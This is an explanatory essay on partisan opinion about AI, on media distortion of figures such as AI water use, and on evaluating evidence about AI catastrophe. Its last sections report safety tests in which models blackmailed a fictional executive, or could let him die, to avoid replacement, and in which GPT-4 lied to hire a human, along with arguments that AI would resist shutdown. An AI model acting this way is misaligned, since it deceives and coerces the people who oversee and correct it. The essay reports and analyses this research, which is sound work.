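The simplest explanation for the reversal in confidence is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Other research shows that such a change can affect opinion even when the policy stays the same. The Environmental Protection Agency endorsed spraying citrus trees with antibiotics under both presidents, so Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) could truthfully attribute the policy to either administration while keeping the scientific arguments the same. The 5,566 participants in their experiment supported the spraying less when they read that it was the policy of the other party's administration.

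Federal AI policy, however, changed along with the president. The Washington Times (2026) describes an administration that favours deregulation and has reversed earlier federal oversight. A Democrat who wanted that oversight would have good reason to lose confidence in the government, whatever the president's party. The surveys cannot distinguish this reaction from dislike of Trump.

The change of president explains the trend in concern less well. Pew's figures do not show how much of the fall in concern among Republicans came before January 2025, and concern among Democrats rose another 5 points between June 2025 and June 2026, although the president did not change.

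Cues from party leaders could account for some of this. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reports that he attacked people who warn of disaster. Republicans have become less worried, as one would expect if they were following him. But most of them still think AI is developing too fast, and in the Vanderbilt poll slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured "regulating AI". Politico's *Poll* (2026) likewise found that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris's voters, but that they were sceptical of letting the industry develop without safeguards.

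Republican politicians have also disagreed with one another. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI. The opinion article *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge* (2026) recounts that Trump ordered his administration that December to sue states that regulated AI and withhold funds from them. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes significant differences between the later proposals for a federal law, one of which came from the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Republican voters could therefore find party leaders on more than one side of the issue.

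Democratic leaders had no common plan on AI for their voters to follow, and Rothschild calls the party "all over the map", yet its supporters have become steadily more worried. They may have been reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI, or responding to news about jobs and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Becoming more worried after reading that news is not necessarily a mistake.

The parties' supporters also have partly different interests. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, da Costa describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates were the group most worried about losing jobs to AI. Graduates now lean Democratic, so some of the difference between the parties may come from the work people do. Chatbots that can draft reports and write software have made graduates' concern more realistic than it was in 2021.

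Partisan differences in values predate the recent change in worry about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, when Republicans in the general public were more worried about AI than Democrats. Even so, Republican officials were less likely than Democratic officials to support government regulation of AI, including audits of hiring software for bias and rules on the use of AI in sentencing. Worry about AI is therefore a poor predictor of which laws someone will support.

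The change of president is thus a convincing explanation for the reversal in confidence, but the causes of the change in worry remain uncertain. To measure leaders' influence, researchers could attribute the same AI proposal to Trump for some participants and to a prominent Democrat for others. In August, Wang (2026) registered an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, that will test a related idea, whether thinking about one's economic or cultural group changes opinions on AI policy. It will have at most 800 participants, so it could easily miss a small difference between the effects of the two kinds of group.

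### What divides legislators

Politicians need to decide where they stand before they can give voters a cue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators did this between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. They identified four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can divide the parties or help them to agree:

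| Trigger | More likely to produce agreement | More likely to divide the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secrecy, privacy or unknown risks | Racial discrimination |
| Policy tool | Notice, consent or research | Formal regulation or a larger government |
| People who take part | Academics, or established firms that AI threatens | Business groups against civil-rights groups |
| Area of policy | Government use of AI in general | Areas where the parties already disagree, such as policing |

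All four affected a 2019 Idaho bill about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that such software was free of bias. Some legislators doubted that racial bias was a problem, and a lawyer for the state's defence attorneys argued that the existing bail system was more unfair than any algorithm. The bill narrowly passed its first committee.

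Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then focused on secrecy, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators replaced the requirement for proof with a requirement for public access to the documents behind the software. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend the bill. These companies would lose business if courts released more people without bail, so an established industry was asking Republicans for regulation. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described an earlier lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. This made the bill part of a wider debate about how government uses technology, not only about crime. Legislators passed the bill unanimously.

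By contrast, the vote on a 2021 Colorado bill followed party lines. The bill concerned discrimination in the software that insurers use to set prices. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified on one side, and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified on the other.

These cases make the triggers plausible but cannot show how much each one matters, because several triggers changed at once. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they could not tell whether the same triggers had caused other bills to fail. Idaho's legislature was also overwhelmingly Republican, so its unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the parties agreed.

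Their survey of 129 state legislators shows a similar pattern. Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to call AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (70 per cent and 76 per cent), but only 38 per cent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats. About half of the Democrats and 18 per cent of the Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Only about 2 per cent of the invited legislators took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

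The AP-NORC poll suggests that the public divides in a similar way. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, worker protection and innovation. They differed more over environmental harm, which was already a partisan subject, and over competition with other countries.

### The 2026 midterm campaigns

AI became a campaign issue in 2026, but neither party had a clear advantage on it. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild describes, 42 per cent of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 per cent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was still the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. They led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

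When surveys let people reject both parties, many do. In AP-NORC's poll two weeks later, 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, but the largest group trusted neither. A July report by Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. Many voters who chose a party in the Times poll therefore probably had only a weak preference.

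Candidates also had reasons not to follow a national party line. Data centres were unpopular enough to cause trouble for both parties. In surveys of competitive states and districts, Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found broad agreement between the parties' supporters on more than a dozen issues, including the risks of AI.

### Why the division over climate is larger

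In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country, a difference of 55 points. The most comparable question about AI is probably YouGov's on very serious risks, where the parties differed by 24 points. They differed by only 7 points on Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI.

The parties have argued about climate change for decades, and their positions are now well known. *Party cues in the news* links Republican scepticism about climate change to a backlash against Democratic leaders whose views appeared in the news. Cues about AI are newer and less consistent, since Republicans disagree among themselves about regulation and Democrats have no common plan. Supporters of both parties also have reasons to fear AI. A conservative parent may worry about what chatbots tell children and a trade unionist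 about jobs, and both may want the government to restrain AI companies.

The division could still grow. Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as AI companies lobby more effectively and legislators move from requiring notice to imposing stricter rules. If Democratic leaders unite behind such rules and Republican leaders unite against them, voters will receive much clearer cues than they did in 2026.

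## How errors spread through the media, with AI's water use as the example

Politicians who take sides on AI also quote facts and figures, but they seldom get them directly from the research. The media environment here means the steps by which a finding reaches the public: a paper, a press release, a headline, repetition by other outlets and social media users, and finally use in a political argument. At each step somebody shortens the finding and may leave out what a reader needs to judge it.

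Suppose a research team tests an AI system on breast scans from a single hospital:

| Step | What people read | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | At one hospital, the system found 90 of 100 tumours (plausible range 83 to 94 per cent) and raised 50 false alarms among 900 healthy patients | |
| Press release | New AI system finds 90 per cent of breast tumours, with few false alarms | The conditions (one hospital) and the uncertainty (the range) |
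| Headline | AI spots nine in ten cancers | The type of cancer and the false alarms |
| Repetition | AI is 90 per cent accurate | The denominator, or what the 90 per cent is a percentage of |
| Political use | Hospitals can manage with fewer radiologists | Any comparison with radiologists |

Nobody in this example invented a number. Reports of AI safety tests can leave out the test conditions in the same way. Writers also make mistakes when converting units, and some errors begin earlier, in the paper itself or in its sources.

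### Exaggeration in press releases

Much of the exaggeration in science news, for which people often blame journalists, is already in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and the 668 news stories that followed.

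They looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, for claims of cause and effect that went beyond the paper's correlations, and for conclusions about humans that went beyond what the paper drew from animals or cells. For example, if a paper reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, a press release announcing that wine causes cancer would count as exaggerated. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the exercise with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the percentage of press releases and news stories that exaggerated:

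| Exaggeration | Year of release | Press releases | News after an exaggerated release | News after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

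The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in the news held up for claims about cause and effect and about animal research, but not for advice. Exaggerated advice is hard to define. A press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating if the paper didn't include that warning.

Both studies found correlations, so they can't show that press releases cause the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested the effect of press releases directly in a trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. They suggested more careful wording for some releases, chosen at random. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence 56 per cent of the time when the researchers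 had suggested more careful claims, and 52 per cent of the time when they had not.

That is a small difference, but press offices were free to reject the suggestions, and many of the other releases were already cautious. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by what they contained when published, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent. This second grouping was not random, so the comparison has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

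The evidence is mixed on whether careful wording reduces coverage, as press officers might fear. In the trial, 55 per cent of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims, and neither of the earlier British studies found that exaggeration clearly helped. Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Their later paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), reports that British press offices made fewer overstated causal claims after the first study appeared, though other changes over those years might explain this.

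These studies covered health research in general, whereas AI companies often announce results on their own websites without a university press office. Exaggeration can also make a technology look better than it is. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. Few items discussed risks thoroughly or explained that the models generate their answers instead of looking them up.

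### Why repeated claims seem truer

Repeating a claim makes people somewhat more likely to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements that few people could check from memory. They later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of the same statements with new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

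*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64 per cent of new ones, compared with 50 per cent if repetition made no difference. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations, which puts the average repeated headline above about 57 per cent of new ones.

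Most experiments repeat a statement only once or a few times, but people may hear a popular claim for years. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with repetition. Knowing the subject offers limited protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the same effect among people whose views the claims contradicted.

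What people do when they first read a statement matters more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, the effect of repetition almost disappeared (0.10) when participants had to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it. Repetition also does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable, but some claims seem implausible only to a reader who does the arithmetic.

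### The bottle of water

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water began as an estimate with a wide range. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, calculated how much water evaporates when GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, answers a request. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers. Power stations also evaporate water, mostly for cooling, and more evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. The calculation adds the two together:

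water per reply = server electricity × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-generation water per kWh)

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its servers use. For Microsoft's average American data centre, Li and colleagues used 0.55 litres of cooling water, an overhead of 1.17 and 3.14 litres for power generation. They assumed that a reply of 150 to 300 words took 0.004 kilowatt-hours:

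0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) = 0.0169 litres, or 16.9 millilitres

At 16.9 millilitres per reply, a half-litre bottle would cover about 30 replies. Cooling accounts for only 2.2 of those millilitres. The total varies by location, from 7.1 millilitres in Ireland to 47.5 in Washington state. The current version of the paper gives a range of roughly 10 to 50 replies per bottle. In April 2023, co-author Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, said a bottle covered 20 to 50 questions and answers in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*.

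The electricity figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Li and colleagues based it on a rough statement by GPT-3's developers about the electricity needed to generate a page of text. Li and colleagues considered the figure conservative because tests of other models had found two and a half to four times as much electricity use.

Some early coverage kept the range. Business Insider's *ChatGPT needs to 'drink' a water bottle's worth of fresh water* (2023) put "every 20 to 50 questions" in its headline. The university's press release, Danelski's *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water* (2023), also kept the range but added that the water came from "our overtaxed reservoirs", which is true only in some places. Gizmodo compared an average "conversational exchange" with ChatGPT to pouring a large bottle of water on the ground. A reader could easily take "exchange" to mean one question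 and one answer.

Other writers kept only the more alarming end of the range. The headline of Government Technology's *How much water does ChatGPT drink for every 20 questions it answers* left out the upper figure of 50, although the article included it. By August 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech firms conceal water and power demands of AI computing* described a bottle of water being used "in as few as 10 queries". Ten is the lowest number in the paper's current range, so the sentence was accurate, but it described the location where each query uses the most water.

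The next month, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, an article by Verma and Tan in The Washington Post, estimated that GPT-4, a newer model, used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email. Verma and Tan had worked with researchers at Riverside on the estimate, which was a new calculation and not a misquotation of the old one. But at the 2023 paper's average American rates of water use per kilowatt-hour, 519 millilitres implies about 0.12 kilowatt-hours for the email, 30 times what Li and colleagues had assumed for a longer reply.

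Verma and Tan wrote that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". The headline omitted this uncertainty, as did Crouse (2024) in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*. Crouse also wrote that the Post's reporting was based on the 2023 paper, which gave a figure of 10 to 50 replies per bottle. Fortune repeated the 519-millilitre figure. In a July 2026 interview for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the blogger Andy Masley described the claim that a single prompt can use an entire bottle as a "really popular statistic".

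AI companies have since published much lower figures. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Google's estimate of 0.26 millilitres of water for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a figure of one fifteenth of a teaspoon, or about 0.33 millilitres, for an average ChatGPT query. WIRED (2025) points out that he didn't define an average query or make clear whether the figure covered training.

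Google's figure is about 2,000 times smaller than the Post's, but it covers only cooling water. It is fairer to compare it with the 2023 paper's figure for cooling water, 2.2 millilitres, which is about eight times as much. Counting the water used to generate electricity would raise Google's figure. At the paper's American rates, a reply that takes 0.3 watt-hours, which is within the range of published estimates, would use about 1.3 millilitres in all, so one bottle would cover nearly 400 replies.

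### A thousandfold error and its correction

*Empire of AI* (2025), a widely read book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a community's resistance to Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. The first edition stated that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's whole population. The blog post *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025) argued that this could not be right.

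Hao had taken the data centre's water use from Google's application to the Chilean government, which gave 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. A government document gave the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. The first figure is about 1,045 times the second. But 5.1 million litres a year divided among 88,000 people is about 0.16 litres each per day for drinking, cooking and washing, which is less than a glass of water.

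The document gave the residents' water use in "litres" instead of "cubic metres", which are 1,000 litres each. The residents had used about 5.1 billion litres, or 159 litres each per day, so the ratio was 1.045 instead of 1,045. After Masley raised the problem, Hao (2025) confirmed the error with her collaborator in Chile, thanked him publicly and accepted responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

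People can usually tell true headlines from false ones, but readers had few clues that this claim was false. Most people don't know how much water a data centre or a Chilean suburb uses, and the source was an official document. Hao had also repeated the comparison in an interview before anybody corrected it.

Hao and Masley still disagree about the figure of 169 litres a second, because it is the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley notes that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its limit. He estimates that the Chilean site would have used about a million gallons a day, or 3 per cent of what the local water system supplies to some 650,000 people. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how far below a permit's limit to estimate actual use, and that companies sometimes ask for a higher limit later. Amazon, for example, asked the government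 of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three existing data centres by 48 per cent.

Hao also corrected a sentence about AI's global water use. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half as much as the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. Hao had written that AI could "consume" this amount. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, while consumption is the part that does not go back, mainly because it evaporates. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw, so the paper's projection for consumption was 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much.

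Masley's critique contains errors too. He converts a million gallons a day into 1.77 billion litres a year, but the correct figure is about 1.38 billion. He also uses 150 to 280 billion litres as the paper's projection for cooling AI data centres worldwide, but that range is for American data centres of every kind in 2028. The paper's figure for AI worldwide is 90 to 140 billion litres, which would have helped his case. Neither error affects his main point about Cerrillos.

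### From "exaggerated" to "hoax"

Masley's best-known post, *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, argues that AI uses very little water compared with other things people do. It also accepts that individual data centres "can sometimes stress local water systems", as other industries do. That qualification got less attention as the argument became part of political debate.

In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The Data Center Water Use Hoax* (Mahmood, 2026). Mahmood estimates that American data centres consumed 200 to 580 million gallons of water a day in 2023, depending on the method, or 0.15 to 0.44 per cent of the national total of about 132 billion. He adds that leaking pipes lose many times more than data centres consume, and that golf courses in Maricopa County, Arizona, use 29 billion gallons a year while the county's data centres use 0.9 billion.

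These figures support the conclusion that data centres use a small share of the country's water, but they don't rule out problems in individual towns. Mahmood also claims that AI infrastructure has never raised water prices anywhere in America, and quotes Masley in support as an "expert", though Masley had told WIRED that he was "just some guy". Masley can be right about arithmetic without a qualification, but a claim about every water system in the country needs evidence from those systems.

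The article contains a unit error of its own, or at least a misprint. It puts Maricopa's data centres at 0.12 per cent of the "country's" water use, but the numbers fit only the county's. As printed, the figure is more than 60 times too high and makes data centres look worse, which is the opposite of what Mahmood was arguing.

He then recommends exempting important data centres from many federal and state permits and environmental reviews. The national share is a weak argument for this, because a site's review would consider the water available there. Some opponents of data centres make the reverse mistake by presenting local shortages as a national emergency. WIRED reports that more than 230 environmental groups told Congress that AI and data centres were threatening Americans' "water security". Fengqi You, an energy researcher at Cornell University, told the magazine that there was no nationwide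 crisis for now, but that data centres would be "a big problem" where water was already short.

### A small national share and a large local one

Ren (2026) pointed out in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, that the United States has no "national reservoir". Data centres mostly get their cooling water from public systems, most of which are small. Ren's example is Newton County, Georgia, where a company planning a data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day. That is about 1/22,000 of the nation's daily freshwater consumption, but it was more than the county had available.

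*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) estimated the water consumption of 472 very large American data centres. The table combines the paper's results with figures from Li and colleagues and WIRED, all converted to litres. The averages per site and per basin are calculated from Guidi and Dominici's totals.

| | Cooling water | Cooling and electricity |
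|---|---|---|
| One GPT-3 reply, US average | 0.0022 | 0.0169 |
| Average large data centre, per year | 157 million | 636 million |
| Google's thirstiest site, in Iowa, 2024 | 3.7 billion | |
| Average for the 16 river basins with the most cooling water, per year | 2.4 billion | |
| All 472 data centres, per year | 74 billion | 300 billion |

Mahmood's national total comes to about 182 trillion litres of fresh water a year. These data centres account for about 0.16 per cent of it, or 0.04 per cent counting only the water used for cooling. Google's site in Iowa uses about 24 times as much cooling water as the average site.

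Two cells are empty in the right-hand column because the water for electricity often evaporates far from the data centre. Guidi and Dominici therefore mapped water for cooling and water for electricity separately. Cooling causes the most concern in dry river basins in the West and the south-central states. Water for electricity is concentrated in a few of the 24 grid regions, often in the East, where coal and gas plants supply much of the power. Three regions account for 59 per cent of this water. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, a permit for cooling alone would not cover much of the water that data centres use.

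This split allows both sides to quote accurate numbers. A campaigner can say that large data centres consume 300 billion litres a year, while a company can say that its new building uses almost no water for cooling. Such a building usually needs more electricity, so some of the water evaporates at power stations instead. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computing and energy, told WIRED that water for electricity should not count towards data centres at all, because people don't normally count it for other industries. Guidi and Dominici include it because electricity planners could reduce it. Either choice is reasonable if the same rule applies to everything being compared.

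Guidi and Dominici's total is uncertain, ranging from 205 to 451 billion litres depending on how efficient the data centres are and how heavily they run. Excluding evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs lowers the main estimate from 300 to 202 billion. They also had to assume the same cooling efficiency at every site, so the figures for basins reflect where data centres are rather than measured use at each one. *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), a news item from the Salata Institute at their own university, clearly explains the difference between the two kinds of water, but gives the 300 billion figure without the range or the question of whether to count reservoir evaporation.

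Comparisons by volume also count a litre in a wet region the same as a litre in a desert. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites an estimate that the West and Southwest had about 20 per cent of American servers but about 70 per cent of the industry's water use when weighted by scarcity. Comparisons with food also ignore where the water comes from. WIRED gives more than 400 gallons for a hamburger, or about 1,500 litres, enough for some 90,000 replies at 16.9 millilitres each. But as Li and colleagues note, agriculture relies mostly on soil moisture, while AI relies mostly on rivers, lakes and groundwater that people could use for other things.

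Annual totals can also hide how much water data centres use on the hottest days, when utilities need enough pipes, pumps and treatment capacity to supply them. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) argues that many communities lack the capacity to meet data centres' peak demand, even if the yearly total is modest. Ren describes a data centre that was the largest water user in a system serving about 70,000 residents, and estimates that it used about 6.5 times its daily average on its busiest day.

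Hao multiplied the Chilean permit's maximum rate by the number of seconds in a year, which probably overstates how much water the site would have used. But an average like Masley's understates how much the local system would have had to deliver at the peak.

### What Americans think of data centres

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026. A quarter had heard a lot about data centres, half had heard a little and a quarter had heard nothing. The table shows what share of all adults thought data centres were mostly good or mostly bad for five things:

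| | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 39% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 38% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 30% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 15% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 27% |

The rest answered "neither", skipped the question or had never heard of data centres. Among Democrats, 50 per cent said that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 31 per cent of Republicans. Adults under 30 were also more likely to say so than those aged 65 and over, by 54 per cent to 26.

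These answers are opinions, so they do not show how many people have their facts wrong. None of the five questions was specifically about water. Someone who knows how little water a chatbot uses could still call data centres bad for the environment because of the coal and gas that power them.

Among people who had heard a lot about data centres, 63 per cent thought the centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 48 per cent of those who had heard a little. Exaggerated stories about water could explain the difference, but so could accurate ones, or living near a building site. People who already disliked data centres may also have read more about them.

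Values probably account for some of the anger as well. Molly Taft, who wrote the WIRED article, suggests that people who eat hamburgers without a second thought object to AI's water use because they don't think AI is worth it. A lower estimate of the water used per query would not change their minds.

Koomey told WIRED that people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers. This is an expert's impression, and none of the surveys described here asked people to estimate how much water AI uses. A survey that did would need to ask separately about a single query, a town with a data centre and the whole country, because someone could overestimate one and underestimate another. It would also need to ask how confident people were, to distinguish misperceptions from guesses. Finally, it would need to specify the AI model and whether to count the water used to generate electricity,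 because otherwise respondents could cite a published figure to defend almost any answer between a few drops and a bottle.

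## Judging evidence about AI catastrophe when experts disagree

No measurement or record of past cases can show whether a claim about AI catastrophe is right, but people can still misunderstand the risk by misreading the evidence or drawing conclusions it can't support. One mistake is to conclude that AI is safe because it hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. Every kind of disaster had a first time, and years of harmless chatbots provide little evidence about the safety of far more capable systems. The opposite mistake is to assume that a catastrophe is likely because nobody can rule it out.

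An unlikely catastrophe can still deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar* defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. It criticises a 2023 editorial in which the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Someone who accepts the rule and puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can consistently support strict precautions. But precautions also have drawbacks, and people who rely on the rule still have to justify putting the chance at 1 per cent rather than one in a billion.

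### Surveys, scenarios and theoretical arguments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a well-known survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The median is the middle answer. If five researchers say 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent, the median is 5 and the average is about 13, but neither measures the risk. Campaigners therefore overstate the evidence when they present 5 per cent as a scientific finding. It is also wrong to say that most researchers consider AI safe, as some optimists might, because at least half of those surveyed gave a chance of 5 per cent or more.

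Academics can also misreport these surveys. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, write that a third of the experts in an earlier survey considered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "bad" or "extremely bad". In that survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, experts in general put the chance of such an outcome at about one in three, which doesn't mean that a third of them expected it.

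Readers can mistake forecasters' detailed scenarios, such as *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for predictions that every step will happen. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 17 per cent chance. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they treat 17 per cent as the total risk, because other scenarios may end in the same disaster.

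Much of the case for catastrophe rests on theory. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that this is a doubtful assumption about intelligence. A person sent to fetch coffee doesn't first gather the world's resources and make sure that nobody can interfere. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body to maintain.

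People who treat Hinton's argument as proof overlook the assumption that Mitchell questions. But the argument doesn't require a machine with feelings, although people who dismiss it as science fiction often suppose that it does. A program could block its own shutdown simply because it had learned to finish tasks. Di Paolo's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that a machine wants to live than against the idea that it might act as if it did.

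### Anthropic's workplace tests

Researchers can also test models by putting them in invented situations and recording what they do. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic misalignment*, a report on such tests of 16 models from several developers. The stated aim was to find harmful behaviour before it caused real harm.

In the main test, each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace it with another model and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately made harmless ways of stopping the replacement look hopeless, so the model could either accept it or resort to blackmail. They did not tell any model to blackmail anyone. In some versions they also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. The table shows how often five of the models attempted blackmail,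 out of 100 runs in each version:

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

The last column is good evidence that the threat and the conflicting goal caused the behaviour, since the behaviour disappeared without them. None of the figures measures how often chatbots blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and at the time Anthropic knew of no real case.

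Many headlines didn't mention that the scenarios were fictional. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) explains this only in the body of the article. The first part of Fox 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, refers to a different test, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Anthropic had called that scenario "extremely contrived". *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) mentions simulations only in the line below the title.

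Exaggeration in health news often begins in the press release, but here Anthropic opened its introduction by saying that everything happened in controlled simulations. Alarming coverage may also lead companies to share less evidence. After similar headlines about an earlier version of the test in May, Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other AI companies from being as open as Anthropic.

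Well-known speakers have also described safety tests without explaining how they were set up. According to Quanta Magazine, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve an online puzzle and pretended to have poor eyesight. He did not mention that the researchers had told the model to hire someone and given it an account and a false name. OpenAI's published description had left this out too. But GPT-4 came up with the eyesight excuse itself, so the test did show that the model could produce a convincing lie.

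### Dismissing the tests because they were artificial

Other people ignore the result and focus only on the test setting. In April 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called Anthropic's study "irresponsible". According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside tests.

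His first point is roughly right. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, on "iterating hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. But Lynch adds that the same prompts then worked on other companies' models, which the team had not been targeting.

The results contradict Sacks's second point. GPT-4o did not attempt blackmail in 85 of 100 runs, and Llama 4 Maverick never attempted it with that prompt. Sacks also said that the models were following instructions, but 12 of the 16 attempted blackmail at least once when the researchers had given them no goal. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent.

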